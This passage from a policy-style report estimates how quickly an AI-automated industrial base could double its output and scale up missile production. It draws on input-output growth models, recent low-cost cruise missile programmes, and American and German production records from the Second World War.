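The first estimate compares the value manufacturers add with the physical capital they use. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints "billions", evidently by mistake.) At that rate, capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then adjust for two factors that lengthen this time, which are that complex factories take time to build and that human labour accounts for roughly half the cost of making capital goods. They expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh these effects, and think superhuman management might cut the doubling time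 by a further factor of two to four. Their final estimate is roughly a year or less.

This calculation covers only manufacturing and leaves out the replacement of worn-out machines. The power stations and mines that supply the factories also have to double, and power generation needs far more capital per dollar of output than manufacturing does. Binder's tables account for both these industries and worn-out machines, so his result is the better estimate of what today's capital could do. The reduction for better management is also a guess about AI that isn't based on factory data.

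The second method estimates how long a robot takes to do work worth its own price. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, and it costs about $100,000, which gives a doubling time of five months. But the price of a robot covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, and a growing robot population needs new factories. If firms normally spread a factory's cost over ten years, doubling in one year makes that part of the cost ten times higher, and rushing construction raises it further. Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about one because AI would also remove the cost of human thinking from making robots. They put less weight on this method than on the first.

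A robot's payback time is a bad measure of growth. In Binder's model, robots pay for themselves in six weeks, but the economy takes around a year to double because its growth is limited by how fast it can produce buildings and machine tools. Construction and machinery together make up more than a third of output in the fast-growing mix, while robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 per cent.

Forethought estimates in its main text that the first doublings would take on the order of a year, but the appendix that derives the figure ends with "on the order of a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, but each of those industries could get materials and machinery from an economy many times its size, which a whole industrial base could not do.

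*AI 2027* also gives a doubling time of about a year. The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and Binder cites their result as consistent with his own. The estimates also share the premise that machines can do all the work.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as producers gain experience. In other industries, costs typically halve after production has doubled one to five times, and robots that cost half as much could multiply twice as fast. If the first doublings take a year each, this speed-up would come one to five years into the expansion, too late for many short buildups.

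### How far to trust the assumptions

These models' results depend mostly on the assumption of full automation. *The AI Industrial Explosion* states that its growth rates follow only once machines can replace people throughout production, and that anyone forecasting slow growth is in effect forecasting that this won't happen. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, commented that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal little about how likely it is. That seems right. The transition model measures time from the point when robots can mine, weld, wire and repair, which may be years after AI can design a missile.

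The model's use of averages can also hide bottlenecks. The tables distinguish 398 industries by the materials they buy, but official figures on capital needs cover only about 70, so the model gives each detailed industry its group's average. It also treats all output within an industry as interchangeable. Suppose 99 of 100 plants making machined parts double their output in a year, but the other plant, whose output stays the same, is the only approved maker of a valve that every missile needs. The model records growth of nearly 100 per cent, but missile output does not grow. A later instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that the long supply chains for robots, chips and other complex machinery could hold growth back more than energy does, and that their limits are harder to work out.

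The lags also leave out queues. Binder later gave each industry its own lag, based on how long its products take to build, and the growth rate hardly changed. But he excluded the multi-year backlogs for aircraft, turbines and transformers. That is reasonable for a steadily expanding economy, where suppliers grow along with their customers, but a state starting a buildup would face the queues that already exist.

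The age of the tables matters less, because factories have not changed so much since 2017 that a one-year doubling time would become ten years. The 2017 set was also the latest available at this level of detail. Binder argues that his figure is conservative because firms chose the production methods in the tables to save labour, and a robot economy could switch to methods that use cheaper, shorter-lived capital. He repeated the calculation with coarser data for 18 countries and mostly found doubling times between 1 and 1.8 years. Those countries do not include China, the most likely rival in the scenarios that motivate this work.

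In 1945, Leontief used his tables to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But he was forecasting the needs of a familiar economy. Binder's model raises machinery's share of output sixteenfold, a change no country has gone through in a few years.

Finally, the transition model assumes a planner who knows every plant's capacity, never orders the wrong part and meets no resistance from owners or neighbours. Superintelligence might come closer to this than any human ministry has, but it would still need accurate data from thousands of firms, and a faulty batch of steel would delay it as much as it would a human planner. The model also assumes that the United States keeps importing what it imports now. A confrontation with a major supplier could stop some of those imports, and American industry would then have to learn to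 make the goods before it could expand their production.

### Why the weak-link models give slower growth

Binder finds fast growth even though he allows less substitution between inputs than Jones and Tonetti do. Each industry combines its inputs in fixed proportions, so a shortage of one material holds back everything that uses it. The elasticity of substitution between materials is zero, compared with 0.3 between tasks in one of the weak-link models.

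The two approaches differ over whether the economy can manufacture its scarce input. In the weak-link models it can't, because the scarce input is human labour. In Binder's model, the economy makes its own workers, steel and electricity, so a scarce input slows growth only to the speed at which the economy can make more of it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out this speed for individual sectors. If solar panels supply all the power, electricity generation takes 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own capital, including everything its suppliers need. Machine tools take about a month. Power is therefore the weak link, and the economy as a whole grows at a rate of 0.48 a year.

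*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) covers both cases in one framework. In that framework, once machines can replace workers, investment brings rapid growth even without research.

Trammell and Korinek also consider inputs that nobody can manufacture, such as land and minerals. If these earn 5 per cent of income, full automation still raises long-run growth more than tenfold. Starting from 2 per cent a year, their formula gives about 27 per cent, which doubles output about every three years. Output could double faster at first because resources would not yet be scarce.

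Binder argues that if machines could do all but one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to the remaining one, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies human checking of AI's work as the final weak link, even if AI carries out 99 per cent of everything else. By the same reasoning, if people had to do only one task in a hundred, production could grow a hundredfold before labour ran short.

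Binder's reply is strong against the claim that weak links would keep growth near its present rate for decades, but it is weaker over two years. Freed accountants can't press explosives or certify a rocket motor the following week, and the shortage of people who already can would limit output until others had trained, even with AI coaching. The reply also assumes that the remaining tasks can absorb more people. If the last task is a test that must run for six months, extra workers will not shorten it.

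## Designing weapons and plants that need less scarce capital

Binder's growth rates so far assume that every industry keeps its 2017 methods, with robots in place of workers. Engineers could also redesign plants and weapons to need less of whatever is scarce. In the input-output model, this lowers the numbers in *A* and *B*, which measure the materials and capital goods needed per dollar of output. The economy then grows faster even if each machine takes as long to build as before. For industry as a whole, later instalments of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimate a doubling time with a central range of four to eight months, about half Binder's earlier figure.

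### Plants without people

The table gives growth rates for plants running at emergency hours, with all output reinvested. The starting rate assumes that builders match the fastest construction times on record and lose no time to permits. None of the rates allows for poorer ores or a switch to renewable power.

| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods, with robots as workers | 0.68 | 12 |
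| No capital or services for human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| The same, plus older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.4 |
| No human workers, better management, shorter-lived equipment, more labour-intensive methods | 1.28 | 6.5 |
| No human workers, better management, shorter-lived equipment, older methods for all comparable goods | 1.7 to 1.8 | 4.5 to 5 |

Machines that work without people need no offices or payroll departments. Binder removes the cost of these and cuts the cost of factory buildings and vehicles by a tenth, because they no longer need washrooms or driver's cabs. He is more confident in this step than in the others, and it requires no technology beyond the robots that the model already assumes. But it saves capital only in new plants, because a firm that has already built its offices recovers little of their cost when the staff leave. A state that began with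 human workers directed by AI would also still need washrooms.

Fast growth makes durable equipment a poor investment. Suppose one machine costs $100,000 and lasts 20 years, while a flimsier one does the same work, costs $60,000 and lasts five. The yearly cost of each is roughly its price times the sum of the interest rate and the share that wears out each year. At 5 per cent interest, the durable machine costs $10,000 a year and the flimsy one $15,000. If investing the same money in more factories would return 70 per cent a year, the durable machine would cost $75,000 a year and the flimsy one $54,000. A state that needs a missile plant for only three years has a similar reason to build it cheaply.

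It is uncertain how much material designers could remove from real equipment, since foundations must still carry their loads and cables their current. Binder took the limits for each type of equipment from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and no measurements support them. More data support his allowance for better management. The best tenth of American plants get roughly 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and he assumes AI could close about a third of that gap, with a modest effect on growth.

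The older methods help because American industry has replaced workers with machinery for decades, which raised the capital needed per dollar of output. In Binder's illustration, a 1947 steel mill employs fifty people and a 2017 mill employs five, but the older mill needs less capital per ton. Cheap robots could fill the fifty jobs. Binder could compare the products of 97 of the 398 industries with those in at least some of the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972 and 1987. The model then used the cheapest method for each, mostly the oldest ones for heavy industrial materials and those of 1987 for machinery.

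All these methods once ran at full scale, so they are better evidence than a design on paper. However, a state would have to recreate machines that manufacturers stopped selling long ago. Until robots were plentiful, the older methods would also worsen the shortage of skilled workers at the start of a buildup, because they save capital by using more of those workers.

### A power system that lasts one year

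Electricity was the slowest sector in Binder's solar-powered economy, so he designed a solar power system for fast reproduction. Most of an ordinary panel's mass is there to keep it working outdoors for decades. Binder's panel lasts one year and resembles the plastic sheeting that farmers lay over fields. Robots would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, including two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

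A system's energy payback time is how long it takes to deliver as much energy as was used to make it. With batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, Binder's system takes about 900,000 joules to make for each watt it delivers. A watt is one joule per second, so its payback time is about 900,000 seconds, or about ten days. Cables, converters and towers account for nearly two-thirds of the energy used to make the system, and the panels for only a sixth.

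That figure leaves out the factories that make the parts. Binder estimates that the system could double in 16 days at best once the energy and time needed to build those factories are included. Delays in moving materials between plants could stretch the doubling time to around a month.

Much of the design uses technology already in service, such as aluminium power lines, steel towers, copper cables and plastic film. The panels are less certain because they need two stacked layers of perovskite, a class of light-absorbing crystals, and no industry yet makes such cells at scale. The iron-air batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but in tests it has lasted hundreds of hours. The ten-day figure reflects what physics and known methods permit, and Binder allows for decades of engineering advances, so a state could not order such a system in the first year of a buildup.

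Abundant power would not make the whole economy double in weeks either. In Binder's model, today's industry without the capital that serves human workers doubles in about seven months, ignoring construction lags. If energy cost nothing, doubling would still take five and a half months, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes Binder's solar design as the only public example of its kind that Epoch knows of. The essay argues that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become, but very little about how hard particular technologies would be to develop with its help. It proposes that researchers define one technology precisely, state what the AI can do and what machinery it controls, and then estimate the time or resources needed.

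Epoch AI argues that even if nobody can model a superintelligence, estimates for weaker AI would still be useful, because if a billion systems as good as top human experts could finish a job in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. It also cites past successes of this kind of reasoning, though it admits that it selected them. In 1903, for example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. A correct calculation of what is possible can therefore reveal little about when someone will build it, which is what matters most to a state with an eighteen-month lead.

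If Epoch AI is right that only one such estimate exists, no one has published one for a missile or the plant that makes it. The closest evidence comes from weapons that human engineers recently designed for cheap, fast production.

### Missiles designed for fast production

The American arms company Anduril (2026) expects to produce its Barracuda-500M cruise missile in the thousands. It says that 70 per cent of the components are commodity products and that workers can assemble a missile in 30 hours with ten common hand tools. It also says its Barracuda missiles need half as many parts as competing products and 95 per cent fewer tools (company material quoted in Sandboxx's *Anduril’s new cruise missile concept could be a boon for American airpower*). The variants of the Barracuda-500 share 90 per cent of their parts, according to Defense Daily, so the same workers can build all of them on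 the same lines. Another manufacturer, the Polish arms group PGZ, plans to make the Barracuda in Poland (Adamowski, *Polish defense giant PGZ to produce Anduril’s Barracuda cruise missile*, 2026).

The US Air Force wants missiles like this to do some of the jobs now done by the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM), which costs more than $1.3 million. Its target price for the new missiles is about $218,000, and Anduril says the Air Force intends to buy up to 8,000 a year from all the competing companies, according to Scanlon (2026), in *US Air Force turns to cheaper cruise missiles it can buy*. Anduril says past purchases of critical munitions peaked in the low hundreds a year.

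If the 30 hours are labour hours, 8,000 missiles would need only about 130 full-time assemblers. Robots on the assembly line would therefore save little, and output would depend on the firms that supply engines, seekers and warheads. The ground-launched version also needs a solid rocket booster, and Anduril has spent $75 million of private capital and $58 million of government money on a rocket motor plant.

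The Barracuda's price is low partly because it carries a much smaller payload. Its range of more than 500 nautical miles is similar to the extended-range JASSM's, but it carries 100 pounds, while the JASSM's warhead weighs about 1,000 pounds. At the target price, each pound of payload would cost about $2,200, compared with $1,300 for the JASSM, so the Barracuda is the better buy only against targets that a small warhead can destroy, such as radars or parked aircraft. Anduril claimed an average saving of 30 per cent over competing products, which suggests that easier manufacture explains only part of the sixfold difference in price.

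Most of these numbers are still plans. The Air Force agreements set terms but do not order any missiles, and the designs have not finished testing and qualification. Anduril introduced the Barracuda family in September 2024 and expects to deliver the first ground-launched missiles in the first half of 2027. So even a missile designed for rapid production will have taken more than two years from unveiling to first delivery, although some of that time was spent waiting for a contract.

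The wider programme has a similar schedule. In May 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with Anduril and three other companies that would allow it to buy more than 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles in three years, starting in 2027. One of the four, Leidos, already has a small cruise missile in use, the AGM-190A. An American gunship fired two of them in combat in Africa, according to *AFSOC gunship launches new Havoc Spear cruise missiles at targets in Africa* (Harper, 2026). Leidos is now organising suppliers across the United States to increase production, according to *Leidos prepares US supply chain for cruise missile production* (Singsit, 2026).

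Interceptors are at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the Pentagon gave X-Bow Systems a contract in its effort to develop a weapon that can stop ballistic missiles for less than $750,000 a shot (Livingstone, *Pentagon awards contract in race to field cheaper interceptors, missiles*, 2026). The Patriot system's PAC-3 interceptors cost several million dollars each. In October Anduril unveiled Steelfin, a family of interceptors that share components and can be configured for different threats (Newdick, *Anduril Unveils Steelfin Family Of Modular Surface-To-Air Missiles*, 2026). Both projects are too new to have a production record.

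### When the next part runs short

A redesign that saves one scarce input may soon run into a shortage of another. In the missile plant example at the start of the report, better design raised yearly hits from 500 to 1,600. Suppose propellant was the limit, with enough for 1,000 motors a year, and the engineers doubled output by halving the size of the motor. The hit rate is again 80 per cent.

But each missile also needs a seeker, the sensor that guides it to the target. If suppliers can make only 1,200 seekers a year, the state can finish only 1,200 missiles, and the total is 960 hits. In general,

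hits per year = hit rate × the smallest of (supply of each part ÷ number needed per missile).

With 1,200 missiles, 40 per cent of the propellant is left over, so more propellant would add no hits. Each extra seeker would add 0.8 hits. The engineers could use the leftover propellant by fitting motors five-sixths of the original size, which would give the missiles more range. Or they could build 800 more missiles that rely on satellite navigation alone. If 40 per cent of those hit, the total would rise to 1,280 hits, but they could attack only stationary targets.

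Boeing argues that the cost of seekers limits how many guided weapons the military can buy. To address this, it has built a cheap radar seeker from off-the-shelf parts (Scanlon, *Boeing unveils cheap radar seeker built from off-the-shelf parts*, 2026).

A superintelligence could work through thousands of such trade-offs in an afternoon and choose the design that best fits the available parts. But it would eventually have to stop changing the design, because each change can require another round of tests.

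### Whether numbers can make up for quality

Cheaper weapons help only if their numbers make up for what each one lacks. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND Corporation report, examines how AI would affect the choice between many cheaper weapons and fewer, more capable ones. It recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI in larger forces.

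Robotic aircraft need no cockpits, ejection seats or trained pilots, and uncrewed vessels need no cabins, which resembles Binder's point about factories without people. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the RAND team estimates that a Chinese J-20, a crewed stealth fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would.

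The team compares the two kinds of force using Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War. If every aircraft can shoot at any enemy aircraft, a side's strength equals the quality of its aircraft times the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. The German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, but three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled that advantage. The RAND analysts think nine to one is probably about the largest advantage in quality any side could achieve against a sophisticated opponent.

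By the same law, 950 simple aircraft would beat 300 that were each nine times as lethal, because 950² (902,500) is greater than 9 × 300² (810,000). If each of the better aircraft cost 4.7 times as much as a simple one, the simple force would also cost about a third less.

This result depends on strength rising with the square of numbers. Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, tested the law on data from several air campaigns and found that air combat does not follow it. Numbers had different effects for attackers and defenders. The table shows how what it takes to offset a nine-to-one advantage changes if strength rises less steeply with numbers.

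| Power of numbers in the formula | Simple aircraft needed for each better one | Cost relative to the better force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 |

On an equal budget, the cheaper force wins if strength rises with numbers raised to a power above about 1.4. RAND's preference for numbers can therefore hold with a lower power than the one it uses, but not if strength rises only in proportion to numbers.

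A cheaper force doesn't necessarily use less of the scarce input. If the 300 better aircraft had two engines each, as the J-20 does, and the 950 simple ones had one each, the cheaper force would need 950 engines instead of 600. Its engines would be smaller and simpler, but if the same few foundries cast the turbine blades for both types, the state might finish the expensive force first.

### Missions without a cheap equivalent

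In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) expects production of cheap, precise weapons to accelerate, drawing on Lanchester's law and the fighting in Ukraine. The fighting is better evidence than a formula, but it is mostly on land, and many useful targets are close to the front. In a war across the western Pacific, a short-range drone would need a ship or aircraft to carry it most of the way, and that ship or aircraft would be expensive and slow to build.

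Payload and survivability are harder to assess because they affect each other. Six cheap missiles cost about as much as one JASSM. If 80 per cent of JASSMs got past the enemy's defences but only 30 per cent of the cheap missiles did, six cheap missiles would average 1.8 hits and deliver 180 pounds of payload, while one JASSM would average 0.8 hits and deliver 800 pounds. The cheap missiles would also use up more of the enemy's interceptors, which may cost far more than the missiles do.

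Some targets need a large warhead. No number of 100-pound payloads would break into a deeply buried command post, though a few might destroy its antennas and power supply. In *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, Montgomery, Sharp and Hacker (2024) describe another advantage of high-performance weapons, which they call virtual attrition. An enemy loses effectiveness by guarding against a weapon, for example by keeping its ships farther away, even if nobody fires the weapon. A cheap missile that the enemy could safely ignore would not have this effect.

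Some of these gaps may narrow. RAND notes in a separate report that cruise missiles carry larger payloads faster than one-way attack drones, while drones can wait over an area at low cost. It expects better technology to blur the difference. Castelion is trying to make the Blackbeard, a cheap hypersonic missile, for a role that has so far required very expensive weapons. The Department of War plans to buy at least 500 a year, but only once the missile passes its tests.

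Military Strategy Magazine argues for combining expensive and expendable weapons, because in the 2026 Iran war the United States and its partners quickly fired high-end munitions that will take years to replace. If cheap missiles could handle 70 per cent of the targets, a stock of expensive ones would last more than three times as long. The plants that make the expensive missiles would then have more time to expand, provided that making the cheap ones did not take propellant, seekers and skilled workers away from them.

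## Production records from the Second World War

Anduril's cruise missiles and their rivals are too new to show how quickly a design made for fast production can produce a stockpile. The American buildup of the Second World War is the best-documented case of a large industrial country arming as fast as it could. The plants kept detailed records, which help show whether capital, materials, labour or know-how limited output. They can't show what superintelligence would achieve, because people managed the whole buildup.

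The aircraft figures below come from the official statistics in *Aircraft and Equipment*. The ship figures come from the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1945* (1946) and cover the yards that worked for the Commission.

| Year | Military aircraft | Heavy and very heavy bombers | Ships | Cargo capacity, million tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 61 | 54 | 0.6 |
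| 1941 | 19,445 | 319 | 103 | 1.2 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2,618 | 760 | 8.1 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 9,616 | 1,949 | 19.3 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 16,334 | 1,786 | 16.3 |
| 1945 (part) | 45,377 | 6,706 | 697 | 7.0 |

The yards built less total cargo capacity in 1944 than in 1943 because they switched to faster ships and military types, which carry less. The total weight of the ships themselves still rose.

*The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, also measures aircraft output by weight, which rose 45-fold between 1940 and 1944, doubling about every nine months. New cargo capacity doubled about every six months between 1941 and 1943. Both rates are faster than the one-year doubling in *AI 2027*, but these were small industries drawing on a large economy, like the fastest-growing sectors in Binder's transition model. Aircraft purchases peaked at a tenth of pre-war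 GDP, according to Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2023), a study of wartime aircraft plants.

American aircraft production started slowly. From July 1940 to the end of 1941, factories delivered fewer than 9 per cent of the aircraft they would build by August 1945. A state with an eighteen-month lead in July 1940 would have used it up by about the time of Pearl Harbor. But part of the delay was political. Field (2025) calculates in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that barely 5 per cent of the period's real defence spending came before the attack. Until the government cut back car production, many small firms preferred civilian orders to aircraft work.

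### Building the plants first

In 1936 the United States had ten yards that could build large ocean-going ships, with 46 slipways between them, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1943* (1943). The Commission began a programme of 50 ships a year in 1937 and doubled it in 1939. Contracts rose to 400 ships a year in 1941, and by the end of that year 40 yards could build such ships. Output peaked in 1943, about two years after the main expansion of the yards.

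Aircraft production followed a similar order. President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes in May 1940, and in August the government set up the Defense Plant Corporation to pay for new factories and own them. Machine tools were scarce from the start and were almost the only goods the government rationed before Pearl Harbor. Their output peaked in 1942. The government contracted for its own aluminium smelters in August 1941, and national aluminium output peaked in 1943. Aircraft output peaked in 1944.

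According to Field, government-owned capital was equal to 8 per cent of the private manufacturing capital stock in 1941, 27 per cent in 1942, 41 per cent in 1943 and 50 per cent in 1944.

To measure the delay between spending and use, Ilzetzki compared each aircraft plant's spending on buildings with the floor space it was using. The two matched most closely nine months after the money was spent. In the earlier single-industry equation, with *k* at 0.8, replacing Binder's six-month lag with a nine-month one lengthens the doubling time from 14 months to between 15 and 16, which only slightly weakens Binder's forecast. But the nine-month figure comes from factories under a government that could give them priority over other projects, and it probably leaves out the time spent choosing sites and negotiating contracts.

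### Aircraft designed before the war

Most of the aircraft models that the United States built in large numbers in 1944 dated from before it entered the war. The B-17 bomber first flew in 1935, the P-38 fighter and the B-24 bomber in 1939, the B-25 bomber and the P-51 fighter in 1940, and the P-47 fighter in 1941. The C-54 transport first flew in February 1942 but was already in design when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

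Manufacturers had most of the designs they needed, so the buildup is a rough test of how much instant design would help under human management. Output still didn't peak until more than two years after Pearl Harbor, and about four years after Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes.

The B-29, a much larger bomber, is the main exception. The Army ordered prototypes in 1940, and the first one flew in September 1942. Factories delivered 92 very heavy bombers in 1943 and 1,161 in 1944. Faster design might have made the B-29 available a year or more earlier, if its engines and factories could also have been ready sooner.

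Design work also continued after production began. Crews in different theatres wanted more armour, more fuel or new radios, and every change on the assembly line risked a delay. From January 1942 the Army Air Forces let the factories build standard models and sent the finished aircraft to modification centres. At their peak these centres employed more than 45,000 people, and a single heavy bomber could need hundreds of hours of work. A superintelligence could redesign a missile every week, but there would still be a trade-off between making the changes and keeping up output.

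### Learning to build faster

The first two Liberty ships, which were simple, standardized cargo ships, each took about 35 weeks (245 days) to build. The average build time fell to 122 days by June 1942, 55 days by the end of that year, and just over 39 days by December 1943. The U.S. Maritime Commission attributes the faster construction to an almost completely fixed design, welding instead of riveting, prefabricating large sections, and close coordination with parts suppliers.

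Shorter build times raise output per unit of capital, the *a* in the formula from the start of the report. If time on the slipway fell in proportion to total build time, a slipway that launched three ships a year at the June 1942 pace could launch nine at the December 1943 pace. Nine ships would still need three times as much steel and three times as many engines as three ships.

Economists have long cited Liberty ship production as a textbook example of a learning curve, in which labour per unit falls as cumulative output rises. The economist Peter Thompson re-examined the yards' records in 2001 and, as Ilzetzki reports, found that a large part of the rise in productivity came from additional capital rather than experience. Thompson also examined cracks in the finished hulls and concluded that the yards had gained some of their speed by sacrificing quality.

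Aircraft plants also quickly cut the man-hours needed to build each plane. Republic's plant at Farmingdale needed 22,200 man-hours for a P-47 in January 1943 and 9,100 a year later. At Boeing's Seattle plant, the man-hours for a B-17 fell from 35,400 to 18,600.

Building more aircraft may have made plants better at building them, but the Army may also have given most of its orders to the plants that were already improving fastest. Those plants would then have ended the war with both the most experience and the highest productivity, even if they had learned nothing from experience. Ilzetzki finds signs of this, since plants that built up more experience had already been more productive during the previous year.

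To avoid this problem, he looked for changes in demand unrelated to how well a plant was run. The Army might choose Boeing over Douglas because Boeing was more efficient, but the balance between bombers and fighters depended on strategy. He therefore predicted demand for each production line from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other lines. His data cover 61 plants and 83 models, with monthly reports of the hours that went into the last aircraft delivered.

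A production line that received 1 per cent more demand raised its output per hour by about a third of a per cent within a year. Productivity measured against both labour and floor space rose by a similar amount. If the same relationship held for large increases in demand, a plant whose orders doubled would become about 26 per cent more productive but would still need nearly 60 per cent more labour and floor space.

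Productivity rose most in plants that were already using their buildings and machines most intensively. Their gains in output per hour were 60 per cent larger than those of less busy plants, and their gains in output relative to labour and floor space combined were twice as large. They switched from building each aircraft almost by hand to production lines, passed work to subcontractors and reduced absenteeism. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". These methods had been available earlier, but the plants hadn't adopted them while orders were small.

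That supports the idea that good managers can get more out of a full factory. But which plants started full was not random. The busier ones were older, for example, though controlling for age does not weaken the result. Ilzetzki also can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of larger-scale production, because the two rose together.

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) uses a very large dataset on American military products. It attributes about half of the fall in unit costs to production experience and half to technological progress that would have happened anyway. A state can gain experience sooner by producing more. Producing more wouldn't speed up that technological progress, but AI research might.

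### The cost of changing products

Field doubts that the war made American industry more productive. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023), he estimates that output relative to labour and capital fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944, and by 5.1 per cent a year between 1941 and 1945. These rates amount to a total fall of about a tenth by 1944 and nearly a fifth by 1945.

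His explanation is that firms suddenly had to make unfamiliar goods, faced shortages, hoarded materials, and stopped and restarted their lines. In his example, a plant makes B-24 bombers at ever lower cost, stops to replace its specialised machine tools, and then starts making B-29s at a much higher cost. Costs fall in every month of production, yet the plant may be no more efficient at the end than at the beginning.

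The conclusion that productivity fell depends on how much a B-29 was worth. It cost about three times as much as a B-24 but flew farther with a larger load. If it was worth three B-24s, the higher price reflected quality and productivity did not fall. There was no market price to measure its worth, because the government was the only buyer. Field deflates output with consumer prices, although munitions made up about 40 per cent of manufacturing in 1944. He considers his comparison of 1941 with 1948 more reliable because both were largely peacetime years. That comparison shows a slower decline of 1.4 per cent a year.

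Field and Ilzetzki disagree less than their main conclusions suggest. Ilzetzki tracks each aircraft model separately, treats every design change as a new model, and drops production lines that ran for less than six months. His method therefore measures improvement on a steady line but misses most of the productivity lost in switching to a new one, which is Field's main concern.

Field's result suggests that frequently switching designs could waste much of the benefit of better ones. It does not prove that a rapid buildup must fail, because a government in a hurry would accept lower productivity across manufacturing if it got the weapons it wanted.

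### The German bomber programme

German arms production more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944. Many historians have credited the increase to Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942. If they were right, one change of management would have transformed an industry within months.

Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005) tested this in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, using the accounts of seven aircraft firms that made up about half the industry. Output per manual worker, measured by value added, grew by 17.3 per cent in both 1938 and 1939, 9.2 per cent in 1940 and 6 per cent in 1941. Under Speer it grew by less than 4 per cent a year.

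The largest gains came early in the production of the Ju 88 bomber. The air ministry chose it as a main weapon in May 1938 and assigned parts of it to several firms. Average labour per aircraft fell from 100,000 hours in October 1939 to about 15,300 in August 1941. Before 1941 the firms' plant and equipment also grew by 18 per cent a year and their manual workforce by nearly 25 per cent. Speer arrived after the firms had built the plants and learned to use them.

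Budraß and his colleagues argue that managers did most of the learning. In any year, about 40 per cent of workers at Junkers, the lead firm, were new recruits, and many stayed only a few months, too little time to become expert. The auditors attributed the savings to assembly lines and better methods. At another firm, Siebel, the number of workers needed for the final assembly of one bomber fell from 9 to 2.2 in two years. *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2010), the published version of the research, adds outsourcing as a second main source of productivity growth.

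If the knowledge was in the management and layout of the plant, AI managers could in principle apply it everywhere at once. Junkers tried something similar by sharing its methods with the other German firms and sending them technical help. Even so, average hours per bomber rose in the spring of 1940, when two new firms joined, because those firms were less efficient at first. The average rose again for a few months in 1941, when the firms switched to a new version of the Ju 88.

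Larger changes did more damage. Heinkel's Oranienburg plant had to switch from building whole bombers to building Ju 88 wings, and then to a different bomber, and its productivity fell each time. Henschel spent part of 1943 preparing to build a new heavy fighter, but the ministry withdrew the order when the preparations were almost complete. Better planning could have avoided that wasted work.

### Which inputs ran short

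Know-how was scarce in American aircraft plants, and managers who had it were scarcer still. The five leading airframe firms grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 each at the end of 1943. *The Production Record* cites a study that identified the time needed to build up management as one of the main limits on how fast firms could expand. Experience in one industry did not transfer easily to another. Ford, a carmaker, took longer to get its Willow Run bomber plant working than most aircraft firms took with theirs. This is the part of the wartime record that most favours the fast view, because a state with superintelligence could run as many copies of a good manager as its computers could support.

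Labour was the main limit on production in Germany. Firms had more plant than they could staff and often could not run a second or third shift. They turned to foreign workers, many of them forced labourers, and to prisoners. By March 1944, concentration camp prisoners made up 53 per cent of the manual workers at Heinkel's Oranienburg plant. Robots would have raised output there without any new construction.

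American plants also stood idle for much of the week. At its busiest, at the end of 1942, the median airframe plant used only 52 per cent of the capacity it would have had with as many workers around the clock as on a full first shift. Enough robots could have nearly doubled output from the same buildings, if suppliers had delivered twice as many parts.

Shortages of parts and materials often limited production. Until the beginning of 1944, there were too few turbine factories to build fast ships at the rate planners wanted. The Liberty ship avoided this shortage by using an older type of steam engine that other firms could make, though this made it much slower. Human engineers managed the change within months, and Coey says the growth models leave out this kind of redesign around a bottleneck.

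Rubber was harder to replace. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* describes it as the one strategic material for which the United States had effectively no domestic source. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all supplies of natural rubber, and the shortage reduced both industrial productivity and military capability. It occurred even though many people had foreseen the danger and remedies were already known, including stockpiles, other rubber plants and synthetic rubber.

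### What perfect know-how would have added

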